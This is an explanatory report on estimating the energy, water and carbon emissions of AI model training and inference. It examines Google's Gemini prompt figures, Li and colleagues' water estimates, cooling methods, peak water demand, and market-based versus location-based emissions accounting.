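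Generating synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, also takes energy. Meta used more than 25 million synthetic examples for Llama 3.1, and for some prompts it generated 10 to 30 answers and kept the best. If every example had taken 30 attempts at half a watt-hour each, the total would be 375 MWh, about 1% of the energy used to train the 405B model. That share is probably much higher for newer models that learn from long reasoning or from agents' work, but the companies don't publish the amounts.

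Few training figures include hardware manufacturing. It made up 14% of BLOOM's emissions, partly because France's low-carbon electricity kept emissions from other sources small.

### Spreading development over replies

To include development in a figure for one reply, an estimator has to divide it among all the replies the model will ever give:

Energy per reply = serving energy + (development energy ÷ replies over the model's lifetime)

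Suppose a final training run uses 100 GWh, which is 10% of the energy spent on development. The total is then 1,000 GWh, and the table shows each reply's share of it.

| Traffic and lifetime | Replies | Share of the final run | Share of all development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million a day for six months | 18 billion | 5.5 Wh | 55 Wh |
| 100 million a day for a year | 37 billion | 2.7 Wh | 27 Wh |
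| 1 billion a day for a year | 365 billion | 0.27 Wh | 2.7 Wh |
| 1 billion a day for two years | 730 billion | 0.14 Wh | 1.4 Wh |

The model and its training are the same in every row, but each reply's share of the energy for all development varies 40-fold with the model's popularity and lifetime. Serving a short reply takes about 0.3 watt-hours. The reply's share of the final run adds between about half and 18 times the serving energy, and its share of all development adds more than four times the serving energy even in the last row. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's reply implies that development adds roughly as much energy as serving. That would fit a model that took less energy to develop than the one in the table, or one that gave even more replies.

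Dividing training energy equally among replies also assigns as much to a one-line answer as to a coding agent's long task. Dividing by tokens or by serving energy would be fairer. It is unclear which model's total should include the energy used for research that benefits several models. Patterson and colleagues compared architecture search to the simulations used to design an LED bulb, since nobody would count the full energy of those simulations against every bulb. Using the architecture from Google's search to train a single chatbot later saved about 15 times the search's emissions.

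A company could avoid forecasting a model's lifetime by dividing all its development energy in a year by all the serving it did that year. Today's use would be assigned some of the energy used to develop next year's models, but the company would count every kilowatt-hour once and could calculate the figure from its own meters. Outsiders can't do the same for an open model such as Llama, because nobody knows how many replies it has generated on other people's machines.

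### The claim that inference uses 90% of the energy

Many papers describe training as a minor use of energy. Niu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that inference takes more than 90% of the power, and Masthan Ali and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it takes nearly 90% of a model's lifetime energy. Both papers cite a 2019 report by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business.

AWS's own statements from that period are about money. *Increasing performance and reducing the cost of MXNet inference*, an AWS blog post about products launched in late 2018, says inference can account for "as much as 90%" of an application's computing costs. A page advertising AWS's inference servers gives a figure of up to 90% of infrastructure spending. An AWS spokesperson told AIwire (2020) that customers spend up to nine dollars on inference for each dollar on training. Later papers changed "up to 90%"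 of some customers' costs to 90% or more of the energy used by large language models.

The original claim was plausible for AWS's customers, many of whom would have trained a modest model once and then run it all day. AWS also sold chips and services that made inference cheaper, so it had a reason to stress the cost of inference. Patterson and colleagues had also cited AWS in 2021, along with an Nvidia estimate that inference was 80% to 90% of the machine-learning workload.

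Companies that develop frontier models divide their computing differently. OpenAI used most of its computing in 2024 for experiments rather than inference or final training runs, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Awesome Capital (2026) quotes Epoch AI's estimate of $6.8 billion for all of Anthropic's computing that year. Training would then be about 60% of spending and inference 40%. Spending is an imperfect guide to energy, but idle time and differences in chip prices would have to be extreme for inference to account for 40% of spending and 90% of energy.

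Inference accounts for 90% of a single model's energy use only once serving it has used nine times as much energy as developing it. For the model in the table above, that means 9,000 GWh, or 30 trillion short replies at 0.3 watt-hours each, which would take 82 years at a billion replies a day. Counting only the final training run, rather than all of development, shortens this to eight years, still far longer than most models stay in service. However, a service that handled 100 million agent tasks a day, at 150 watt-hours each, would use 9,000 GWh in 600 days.

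Inference could therefore come to dominate energy use as agents spread. Niu and colleagues cite a Gartner forecast that more than 80% of data centres' accelerators will be dedicated to inference by 2028. Such forecasts need careful reading because some inference is part of model development. Chips that generate answers for reinforcement learning or produce synthetic data are running inference, and a hardware survey would count them that way, but their electricity belongs to development.

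## Calculating water use

Nobody meters the water behind a single reply. Estimators take an energy figure and multiply it by the water that each kilowatt-hour requires, so an error in the energy carries straight over to the water. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, set out the usual formula:

Water = (computing energy × on-site WUE) + (total energy × water intensity of the electricity)

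The first term gives on-site consumption and the second gives off-site consumption. Total energy is computing energy multiplied by PUE. One litre per kilowatt-hour equals one millilitre per watt-hour, which makes small figures easy to check.

The formula can also give withdrawal if both factors are for withdrawal, but the result is much larger. Li and colleagues estimate the US average for electricity at 43.8 litres withdrawn and 3.1 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour. Most of the difference is river or lake water that passes through a power plant's cooling system and goes back warmer.

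A full account would add a share of the water used to make the servers, spread over their working lives. Li and colleagues give a term for this but leave it out of their own estimates because chip makers publish so little data. The omission may matter. Apple attributes 99% of its water footprint to its supply chain, although it is an imperfect comparison because it mostly sells devices.

### Cooling methods and their cost in electricity

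Most on-site water use depends on how the building releases its heat outdoors.

| Method | How heat leaves the building | Water on site | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | Water evaporates over large surfaces | Used for most of the year; about 80% of the intake evaporates | Low, even in hot weather |
| Outside air with evaporative help | Fans bring in outside air, and evaporating water cools it above about 29°C | Used on hot or very dry days; about 70% of the intake evaporates | Low in mild weather |
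| Dry cooling | Fans blow air over sealed coils, with refrigeration if needed | None | High in hot weather |

"Closed-loop" usually describes the liquid that cools the chips, so an operator can truthfully advertise a closed loop and still evaporate a lot of water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a data centre under construction in Indiana whose liquid cooling system recirculates the same water. But its owner has also secured 30 million litres a day for evaporative cooling in very hot weather.

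Dry cooling takes more power than evaporative cooling. According to company disclosures that Han and colleagues collected, water-cooled sites use 25% to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. The difference is smaller over a whole year. Of one company's two sites in Nevada, the one that mostly avoids evaporation has a PUE 6.4% to 10.2% higher than the other.

Dry cooling therefore saves water on site but increases water use at power plants. Suppose a site with a WUE of 1.15 and a PUE of 1.10 switches to dry cooling, and its PUE rises by 8%. For each kilowatt-hour of computing, it saves 1.15 litres on site but uses 0.09 kilowatt-hours more electricity. At 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, a high figure that includes hydropower, generating that electricity consumes 0.4 litres. The switch still saves 0.75 litres overall, but a site that evaporated only 0.4 litres before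 the switch would save nothing. The extra demand for power also comes on hot afternoons, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

The amount of heat a site must remove sets a rough upper limit on its WUE. Removing a kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation takes about 1.5 litres of water, so a site with a PUE of 1.18 should evaporate at most about 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing. Microsoft's Arizona site has that PUE and a WUE of 1.63. Li and colleagues also write that data centres can evaporate up to 9 litres per kilowatt-hour of server energy, several times what removing the heat would take.

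### Google's prompt, on site and off

Elsworth and colleagues applied only the first term of the formula. They took the 0.24 watt-hours of Google's median Gemini prompt, subtracted the 0.02 for cooling and power conversion, and multiplied by the company's WUE:

(0.24 − 0.02) Wh × 1.15 mL/Wh = 0.25 mL

The published figure is 0.26 millilitres. Rounding can explain the difference, because an unrounded energy figure of 0.242 watt-hours would be enough. The paper also has two water figures for the narrower measurement of 0.10 watt-hours, 0.15 millilitres in the text and 0.12 in a table. The table is correct, because multiplying 0.10 by 1.15 gives 0.115.

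For the second term, the best-known source is the previous edition of the Berkeley Lab study. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimated that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023 and consumed 66 billion litres of water on site. Generating their electricity consumed nearly 800 billion more, or 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour. Applied to Google's prompt, that is:

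0.24 Wh × 4.52 mL/Wh = 1.08 mL

The total is then about 1.3 millilitres, five times the published figure. The conversion is rough because Google serves prompts from many countries and 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour is an American average. If gas plants supplied all the electricity, the total would be 0.4 millilitres, using Epoch AI's figure of 0.6 litres per kilowatt-hour.

Either way, a half-litre bottle of water is enough for hundreds of short prompts. If Bahi's estimate of 150 watt-hours per task is right, one long job for a coding agent would consume about 0.8 litres at the same rates.

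### Half a litre for 10 to 50 responses

The most widely repeated water figure comes from Li and colleagues, who estimated that GPT-3 consumes 500 millilitres of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses, or 10 to 50 millilitres each. The table shows their result for an average US site alongside Google's.

| | Google, as published | Google, with off-site water | Li and colleagues, US average |
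|---|---|---|---|
| Computing energy | 0.22 Wh | 0.22 Wh | 4 Wh |
| On-site water | 0.26 mL | 0.26 mL | 2.2 mL |
| Off-site water | Not counted | 1.1 mL | 14.7 mL |
| Total | 0.26 mL | 1.3 mL | 16.9 mL |

Two choices produce the 65-fold gap between the first and last columns. Li and colleagues assumed about 18 times as much energy, and they counted off-site water, which raises the water per unit of computing energy by a factor of 3.7. Google's researchers called their figure orders of magnitude lower than earlier ones, but they were comparing on-site water with a total. Adding off-site water to Google's figure still leaves a 13-fold gap, almost all of it due to the difference in energy.

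The 4 watt-hour figure comes from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, which put the energy for 100 pages of text at around 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or 4 watt-hours per page. Li and colleagues used the energy for a full page for a reply of 150 to 300 words, to allow for processing the prompt and running the rest of the server. They call this conservative and cite an estimate of about 10 watt-hours per request for Llama 3 70B. That estimate is well above the measurements of Llama 3.1 70B described earlier, which range from 0.04 watt-hours per request on full servers to 1.72 when requests run one at a time. The 4 watt-hour figure may have been reasonable for GPT-3 when it was new, but it is much too high for a short reply from a current chatbot.

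Li and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 used 700,000 litres of water on site, or 5.4 million litres including off-site water. Both figures are about 10% too high because the team treated 1,287 MWh as server energy, when Patterson and colleagues had already multiplied server energy by a PUE of 1.1 to get that number.

Mistral's life-cycle assessment found that a 400-token response from its assistant, Le Chat, consumes 45 millilitres of water and causes 1.14 grams of emissions, according to Elsworth and colleagues' summary. The water figure is 34 times as high as Google's, even when Google's includes off-site water. A life-cycle assessment covers the supply chain as well as day-to-day running, so it has a wider boundary than Google's study, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

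The emissions allow a rough estimate of the energy. If all 1.14 grams came from French electricity, at the 0.057 kilograms per kilowatt-hour used for BLOOM, the response took 20 watt-hours. The water use would then be 2.3 litres per kilowatt-hour, an ordinary value. At the US data-centre average of 0.34 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the response took 3.4 watt-hours and the water use would be 13 litres per kilowatt-hour, more than is normal even for a grid dominated by hydropower. Manufacturing must account for some of the emissions and water, so both energy figures are upper limits. The most likely explanation is that Mistral's assessment assumed or measured far more energy per response than Google did, but the summary gives no energy figure to confirm this.

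### Who should be charged for off-site water

Estimates of the off-site share vary considerably. Shehabi and colleagues put it at 92% of the total. Harvard researchers Guidi and Dominici studied 472 large US data centres and attributed about three-quarters of their 300 billion litres of annual water use to electricity, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Data Centers Consume 80-215% More Water When Power Generation Is Included* (2026) implies a share of 44% to 68%.

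Estimates of the water used to generate electricity depend heavily on hydropower. Shehabi and colleagues assign the water that evaporates from a dam's reservoir to the electricity the dam generates, which makes hydropower appear very water-intensive. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives 2.1 gallons (7.9 litres) per kilowatt-hour for the Pacific Northwest, which has many dams, and 0.13 gallons (0.5 litres) for California, a figure it attributes to solar power.

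But reservoirs also store water for farms and cities and hold back floods, and they would lose nearly as much to evaporation if every data centre in the region closed. It is therefore questionable to attribute all of the loss to electricity, or to attribute a share of it to a new customer when the dam was built decades ago. On the Southern Alliance's figures, generating the extra electricity for a new data centre consumes about 0.75 litres of water per kilowatt-hour at a gas plant, or 2 litres at a nuclear plant.

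Ben Townsend, Google's head of infrastructure and sustainability, told Latitude Media that the company focuses its reporting on direct water use, where it has operational control, and reduces its indirect use by buying clean energy. Wind and solar power need almost no water, which partly supports this approach. Shehabi and colleagues leave out clean energy contracts because they have no data for individual sites, but say including them could change the result significantly.

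Even so, leaving out off-site water altogether rewards a company for shifting its water use to power plants. Li and colleagues argue that companies should report the water used to generate their electricity, as they already do for emissions. The most useful disclosure would list on-site water, water consumed at fuel-burning and nuclear plants, and reservoir evaporation separately. The figure of 4.52 litres describes the water associated with data centres' share of the existing grid, while a figure nearer 0.75 litres describes what another gas-powered site would add.

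### The same prompt in different places

Li and colleagues used factors for individual Microsoft sites. The table applies those factors to the 0.22 watt-hours of computing energy in Google's prompt.

| Location | On-site water | Off-site water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.004 mL | 0.39 mL | 0.39 mL |
| Texas | 0.06 mL | 0.36 mL | 0.42 mL |
| US average | 0.12 mL | 0.81 mL | 0.93 mL |
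| Arizona | 0.36 mL | 1.29 mL | 1.65 mL |
| Washington State | 0.21 mL | 2.40 mL | 2.61 mL |

Washington has the highest total water use, but over 90% of it is off site, in a region that gets much of its electricity from dams. Arizona has the most on-site use, and water is much harder to replace there. Ranking the sites by total volume would favour moving computing from Washington to Arizona, but the opposite is probably better.

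Researchers can weight each litre of water used by how scarce water is where it comes from. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) cites an estimate that the US West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's servers but around 70% of the industry's scarcity-weighted water footprint. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) reports that two-thirds of new data centre construction since 2022 has been in areas with high water stress.

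The source of the water matters too. Municipal systems supply 97% of data centres' water, according to the Water Foundation, and most of it is fit to drink. Using treated wastewater instead spares the drinking supply, but evaporating it still leaves less water for people downstream if a town would otherwise have returned it to a river.

### The hottest day of the year

The capacity of pipes and treatment works often limits local water supply. A utility has to be able to meet demand on the hottest day, when lawns, households and cooling systems all need water. Offices and homes typically use 1.5 to 2.5 times their daily average on the day they use the most water. Han and colleagues found that this ratio often reaches 6 and sometimes exceeds 10 for data centres with evaporative cooling.

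*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) reports an extreme case in Wisconsin, where a Microsoft facility uses an average of 87,000 litres a day but the requested peak supply is 2.6 million, 30 times as much. In West Des Moines, Iowa, large data centres used 4.3 times their monthly average in the busiest month. An annual total, or a WUE averaged over a year, would not show the Wisconsin peak, but the utility must still build enough capacity to supply it.

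Han and colleagues estimate that 100 MW of computing equipment with evaporative cooling needs a peak water allocation of about 2 to 9 million litres a day, and more in hot climates. In a 2006 federal survey, the median water system serving over 10,000 people had spare treatment capacity of less than 1 million litres a day. That capacity has probably not changed much since, because utilities usually add capacity only as their populations grow.

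Han and colleagues collected the figures below from utility data, planning records and company or press statements. Most are allocations or requests, and actual use may be far lower.

| Place | Peak supply, litres a day | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin town | 4.5 million requested | The developer pays over $100 million for upgrades |
| Newton County, Georgia | 23 million requested | Could use up the county's spare supply |
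| Virginia county | 7.6 million, rising to 30 million | The county expects less water for other development and must find new sources |
| Indiana development district | 30 million allocated | The full supply should arrive in 2031, after a regional project costing over $1 billion |

Some sites use a lot of water all year round. Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, used over a billion gallons in 2024, or more than 10 million litres a day, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Data Centers, Water, and the Strain on Local Resources*. The Wisconsin facility's average of 87,000 litres a day is less than a hundredth of that. An average across data centres is therefore almost useless to a town considering whether to host one.

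National totals look modest compared with these local figures. Han and colleagues project that if US data centres' efficiency stays at the 2024 level, they will withdraw 0.6% to 1.1% of the public water supply in 2030 and need 2.6 to 5.5 billion litres a day of new peak capacity. For comparison, New York City's average supply is about 3.8 billion litres a day. The new capacity would cost $7 billion to $58 billion, which is small for the AI industry but large for the host towns. If efficiency improves by 10% a year, the data centres would need only 0.9 to 2.3 billion litres a day of new capacity.

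Supporters of data centres often point out that farming uses far more water. Arizona's alfalfa growers alone use about 423 billion gallons a year, according to Latitude Media, roughly 24 times what all US data centres consumed on site in 2023. This comparison is a good reply to claims of a national shortage, but it doesn't help a water utility whose pumps are all in use in July.

### Company figures and replenishment

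Han and colleagues compared the 2024 US figures of five unnamed large operators. WUE ranged from 0.10 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour, while PUE ranged from 1.08 to 1.16. The operator with the lowest PUE also had a low WUE, 0.14. Saving water at a given site usually takes more electricity, but a company that builds in cool places, or runs its servers warmer, can keep both low.

Meta is the only one of the four largest cloud and internet companies to publish its off-site water use, which Latitude Media reports was more than 20 times its direct use in 2024. Amazon tracks its off-site use but has not released the figures, saying the industry lacks a common standard. Data for individual sites are even scarcer. When researchers in California asked water providers in areas with many data centres for usage figures, none responded, according to LAist.

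All four companies have promised to become "water positive", meaning they will replenish more water than they consume. According to the slides *Environmental Costs of the AI Boom*, Google aims to replenish 120% of its freshwater consumption by 2030, and Meta aims for 200% in highly stressed regions and 100% in moderately stressed ones. ESG Dive reports that Microsoft claimed earlier this year to have replenished more than its data centres used.

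Replenishment is an offset. A company pays for projects such as repairing leaks or restoring wetlands, estimates the volume of water they save or return to nature, and subtracts that volume from its own consumption, although its data centre still evaporates as much water as before. Whether a project helps the people who share the data centre's water depends on whether it is in the same river basin and delivers water in the dry season.

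The volume credited also depends on whether off-site water is counted. If a company replenished 120% of the on-site water for the Gemini prompt above, it would return 0.31 millilitres, less than a quarter of the 1.3 millilitres that includes off-site water. An annual credit also does not reduce peak demand. The Wisconsin facility could replenish its small yearly total many times over and still need 2.6 million litres on a hot day. Han and colleagues propose an approach called "Pipe Neutral", in which companies also fund enough new supply capacity, or savings elsewhere in the system, to offset their peak demand.

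### Checking a large water claim

The quickest way to check a headline's water figure is to divide it by the electricity used and compare the result with known factors, which come mostly from Li and colleagues.

| Litres per kWh | What the figure probably counts |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | Water consumed on site |
| 0.5 to 10 | Water consumed to generate electricity, near the top of the range where hydropower dominates |
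| About 44 | Water withdrawn for US electricity, without hydropower |
| About 386 | Water withdrawn for US electricity, with hydropower |

Confusing withdrawal with consumption is a common mistake. Li and colleagues projected that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027 and consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* repeats the withdrawal figure as AI's "water footprint", a term that Li and colleagues normally use for consumption. In 2025, the writer Andy Masley said that Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* made a similar mistake.

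Masley also found a unit error in the book. Hao had written that a data centre Google planned in Chile would use about a thousand times as much water as the 88,000 residents of the surrounding district. The district's figure was in cubic metres but labelled as litres, and Hao has since corrected the passage. With the correct units, the data centre's planned supply was about equal to the district's use. Dividing the mislabelled figure by the population would have exposed the error, since it gives each resident less than a litre a day.

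The United Nations University study *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, June 2026) estimates that the water footprint of data centres' electricity will be 9.3 trillion litres in 2030. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* compares this to the basic domestic water needs of all 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa. Dividing the footprint by the study's projected 945 TWh of data-centre electricity use gives 9.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. This is more than twice Berkeley Lab's US factor and close to Li and colleagues' 9.5 for Washington State, so it very likely includes reservoir evaporation.

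It also covers all data centres. The study projects that AI will use about 40% of their electricity in 2030, according to the *Mail & Guardian*, which would make AI's share about 3.7 trillion litres. UN India's *AI's environmental costs threaten water, land and climate* describes the whole amount as "AI-related water consumption". The Science Media Centre in New Zealand described it as water used to cool AI data centres and said it would meet the world's drinking needs for 1.6 years. But *Energy, Water Use and Pollution of AI and Data Centers Rival Most Countries* (Borenstein, 2026) points out that the study didn't examine cooling water.

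The comparison with Africa is arithmetically correct but easy to misread. Dividing 9.3 trillion litres among 1.3 billion people gives each person 20 litres a day, a bare minimum for drinking, cooking and washing. The same volume would supply far fewer people if each used as much water as a typical American.

The TechRadar article *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* (Amir, 2026) reported in September that data centres in seven states use more water than all of California's cities. The page's summary says they "consume" 10.4 million acre-feet. An acre-foot is about 1.23 million litres, so this is nearly 13 trillion litres, 15 times Berkeley Lab's national total for 2023, which includes off-site water.

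The number comes from *Water Behind the Watts*, a report by Ceres, a group that promotes sustainable investment. Ceres wrote that data centres in these states "depend on about 3.4 trillion gallons of freshwater annually for electricity". Bloomberg Law's *Data centers use more water than California cities, study says* (2026) converted the gallons into acre-feet and compared the result with the needs of California's cities, about 8 million acre-feet.

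The seven states have about half of the country's data centres. If they used half of the 176 TWh, the claim works out at about 146 litres per kilowatt-hour. Growth in demand since 2023 would lower that figure somewhat, but the result would still be far too high to be plausible for consumption. The figure falls between the two withdrawal factors in the table, as expected for a mixture of ordinary power plants and hydropower.

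Latitude Media reports that only 194 of the more than 1,400 power plants in Ceres' study disclosed their water use. For the rest, Ceres used factors from the World Resources Institute, whose *Guidance for Calculating Water Use Embedded in Purchased Electricity* covers both withdrawal and consumption. Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* describes the results as withdrawals and puts California's alone at almost 1.4 trillion gallons, which it attributes to the state's hydropower.

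Ceres probably counted water that flows through turbines and straight back into the river, where the next dam can reuse it. Evaporation cannot explain California's share, which is over six times Berkeley Lab's off-site total for the whole country, even though that total includes evaporation from reservoirs.

Texas power plants provide another check on Ceres' figure for data centres in seven states. Axios' *Texas power plants use more water than data centers* (2026) reports a Sierra Club analysis of federal data, which found that the state's gas, coal and nuclear plants consumed 116 billion gallons in 2024 to supply all their customers. Ceres' figure is 29 times as high. Ceres' broader finding, that generating electricity takes more water than cooling servers, agrees with Berkeley Lab's. The comparison with California's cities is not valid, because it compares water that mostly returns to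 rivers with water that cities need delivered to homes and businesses.

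## Converting electricity into emissions: average, marginal and contract-based factors

Estimators convert electricity use into emissions by multiplying it by a factor, usually in grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The same kilowatt-hour can have several legitimate factors, because people use emissions figures for two purposes. A company needs its share of what power plants have already emitted for its annual report, but when deciding whether to build a data centre, it needs to know how much more the plants would emit if it went ahead.

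Inventory accounting divides up existing emissions. Consequential accounting estimates how a decision changes emissions, which requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, whose rules most companies follow, describes both as useful in *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* but wants companies to report them separately.

### One grid, three factors

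A hypothetical grid supplies 100 GWh in a year, 60 from wind, hydropower and nuclear plants and 40 from gas. Burning natural gas releases about 180 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of heat, so a plant that turns half the heat into electricity emits about 360 grams per kilowatt-hour of electricity. At that rate, the grid's gas plants emit about 14,400 tonnes a year.

- Average intensity is total emissions divided by total generation, here 144 grams per kilowatt-hour.
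- Short-run marginal intensity covers the existing plants that respond when demand changes. Wind farms and nuclear plants usually run as much as they can already, so a gas plant burns more fuel and the factor is 360.
- Long-run marginal intensity also covers the plants that companies build, or keep open, because demand has changed. If developers meet three-quarters of a new data centre's demand with wind and solar and a quarter with gas, the factor is 90.

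An annual report needs the average factor, because customers' emissions calculated with it add up to the true total. If every customer on this grid used 360, their reported emissions would total 36,000 tonnes, 2.5 times what the plants emitted.

Short-run marginal intensity suits hour-by-hour scheduling. Suppose an AI company can run a batch of experiments at noon, when the grid averages 100 grams per kilowatt-hour, or at midnight, when it averages 250. If a gas plant would meet the extra demand at both times, the choice makes no difference to emissions, despite the lower average at noon. But if solar farms are switching off panels at noon because they have more power than the grid can use, the experiments can run on electricity that would otherwise be wasted, which emits 360 grams less per kilowatt-hour than running them at midnight.

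For a new campus, the long-run factor is the most relevant, because the site will draw power for decades and other investors will respond to its demand. The short-run factor is more accurate for the first few years, before new plants can open. If a campus runs on its own gas turbines, its factor is the turbines' emissions per kilowatt-hour.

### Location-based and market-based reports

Companies report emissions from purchased electricity as Scope 2. Since 2015, the GHG Protocol has required a location-based figure, which uses the average emissions intensity of the grids where a company operates. Companies with contracts for particular sources of electricity must also report a market-based figure, which reflects those contracts.

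Most market-based claims rely on certificates, each representing one megawatt-hour of clean generation. A company can buy them with the electricity or separately. If one company on the imaginary grid buys certificates for 20 GWh of wind power, it reports zero emissions for 20 GWh of its use. The other customers should then use the residual mix, which is the average emissions rate of the generation nobody has claimed. Here that is 14,400 tonnes over 80 GWh, or 180 grams per kilowatt-hour.

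Many places have no published residual mix, and the current rules let customers there use the ordinary average of 144. The other customers would report 11,520 tonnes between them, so nobody would report a fifth of the grid's emissions.

Neither method measures how a power purchase changes total emissions. If a new AI campus contracts for the whole output of an existing nuclear plant, its market-based emissions figure is zero. But the plant's former customers still need electricity, and gas plants may burn more fuel to supply it.

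### One response, four answers

Elsworth and colleagues report that Google's average location-based factor for 2024 was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour. Clean energy contracts reduced this by 251, to a market-based factor of 94. The table applies both factors to the 0.24 watt-hours of Google's median prompt and to a training run that uses 100 GWh. The last two rows are illustrative.

| Factor | Grams per kWh | One 0.24 Wh response | A 100 GWh training run |
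|---|---|---|---|
| Google's location-based average | 345 | 0.083 g | 34,500 tonnes |
| Google's market-based average | 94 | 0.023 g | 9,400 tonnes |
| An efficient gas plant responding to demand | 360 | 0.086 g | 36,000 tonnes |
| A new campus that leads to half new gas, half new wind and solar | 180 | 0.043 g | 18,000 tonnes |

An older gas plant that turns only a third of its fuel's heat into electricity would emit 0.13 grams for the same response. Emissions per response at the new campus could range from nearly zero, if its demand led only to new clean plants, to 0.086 grams, if it led only to efficient gas plants. The gas figures exclude methane leaks from wells and pipelines.

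The location-based and gas figures are close by coincidence, because Google's average covers very different grids. In France, where the average used for BLOOM was 57 grams, the factor for a gas plant would be six times as high.

Google's published emissions figure of 0.03 grams per prompt is the sum of 0.023 grams from electricity, calculated with a market-based factor, and 0.010 grams mostly from manufacturing the hardware. With the location-based factor, the total would be 0.093 grams, about three times as much.

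The choice of method also affects Google's claim that emissions per prompt fell 44-fold in a year. Electricity emissions alone fell 47-fold, because energy per prompt fell 33-fold and the market-based factor fell from 135 to 94. With the location-based factor, which fell only from 366 to 345, the reduction in electricity emissions would be about 35-fold. With either factor, most of the reduction came from using less energy per prompt.

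### Why marginal factors are hard to observe

A grid operator's records show which plants ran, so analysts have to estimate which would have run without a particular data centre. They can estimate short-run marginal intensity by comparing hourly changes in emissions with hourly changes in demand. This shows how plants responded to past swings in demand, but they may respond differently to a large load that never switches off. Analysts can also simulate the grid with and without the load, or use market data to find the plant that set the price in each hour and assume that it would meet a small increase in demand.

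These methods can disagree about a single hour. Suppose a hydropower dam releases more water at noon to meet extra demand. A method based on market data would give a factor of zero. But a gas plant may have to make up for the missing water that evening, so a simulation that tracks the reservoir could give 360. Crowded transmission lines cause similar disagreements, because the plant that responds may be on the other side of a bottleneck from the plant that appears to set the price.

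Long-run factors come from capacity-expansion models, which calculate the cheapest set of plants to build over several decades. Running such a model with and without a new load shows how the load changes what gets built. The result depends on the assumed gas prices, subsidies, transmission lines and delays in connecting new plants. On the imaginary grid, the factor would rise from 90 to 360 if new wind and solar farms could not get connected and gas plants supplied the whole load.

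Evidence on which kind of factor better predicts real changes is mostly indirect, because nobody can run the same grid with and without a given change. The most useful test so far comes from studies of clean energy purchases. Under a short-run factor, each megawatt-hour of new solar power counts as avoiding the emissions from fuel that existing plants no longer burn. But a modelling study in *Joule*, summarised by Princeton Engineering, found that buying enough clean energy to match a year's consumption did almost nothing to reduce long-term emissions in the United States, because the purchases could largely replace solar and wind farms that developers would have built anyway.

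That supports using long-run factors for decisions that last decades, but the test is somewhat circular because the model already assumes that investors respond to prices and demand. Real investors may respond slowly or not at all. A sensible emissions estimate for a campus opening next year would use the short-run factor until new plants can open and the long-run factor after that, and would be published as a range.

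### Three ways to buy clean power

Large AI companies buy a lot of clean electricity but disagree about how much credit each purchase deserves. Suppose a data centre draws a steady 100 MW, or 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. Its owner pays for a new solar farm on the same grid, which generates the same amount each day by producing 240 MW for ten hours.

Under annual matching, the owner compares yearly totals and reports 100% clean electricity. Under hourly matching, the solar farm covers only the ten hours a day when it produces power, or 42% of the data centre's use. The other 1,400 megawatt-hours each day come from the grid at night. If gas plants supply them, generating them causes 504 tonnes of emissions.

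The solar farm also sends 1,400 megawatt-hours more to the grid during the day than the data centre uses. If this surplus lets gas plants burn less, it avoids 504 tonnes of emissions, and reporting zero is fair. If the grid already has more solar power at midday than it can use, the surplus avoids nothing, and reporting zero leaves out all the night-time emissions.

A third approach, sometimes called emissionality, is to buy clean power wherever it avoids the most emissions. Coal plants emit roughly 1,000 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so the same solar farm would avoid 2,400 tonnes a day on a grid where it replaced coal, compared with at most 864 where it replaced gas. The farm could be thousands of kilometres from the data centre, because carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever it is emitted.

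The best argument for annual matching is that it is simple enough for thousands of companies to take part. Trellis' *What's next for new rules on power supply emissions* (2026) quotes Bob Redlinger of Apple, who judges any rule by whether it adds clean energy and says the current ones "have been very successful". Companies with emissions targets signed contracts for nearly 128 GW of clean power in the United States from 2014 to November 2025, according to the Clean Energy Buyers Association, which opposes mandatory hourly matching. Todd Jones, writing for the Center for Resource Solutions, which certifies renewable energy, argues that it makes little sense to turn buyers away when non-emitting sources supply only about 42% of US electricity.

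Companies have contracted for 128 GW, but developers would have built some of it without a corporate buyer because wind and solar power have become cheap enough in many places. The current rules also accept certificates from old plants.

Supporters of hourly matching with local delivery point out that a data centre can't use solar power at night without storage, or draw power from a separate grid. Annual matching also gives companies no reason to pay for what a clean grid lacks, such as batteries, plants that run in all weather, and computing jobs that can wait. Hourly matching makes clean power more valuable when it is scarce. According to the GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*, the association of European grid operators supports hourly matching, and Britain's grid operator found that it can encourage storage and flexible demand. *Comments on the GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision*,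 from researchers at a Swiss university of applied sciences, concludes that the benefits outweigh the added complexity, especially on grids that already have a lot of wind and solar power.

A company could meet an hourly clean-energy target by contracting with an existing hydropower or nuclear plant, which adds no clean energy. Many energy researchers therefore also want the power to come from new plants, a requirement known as incrementality.

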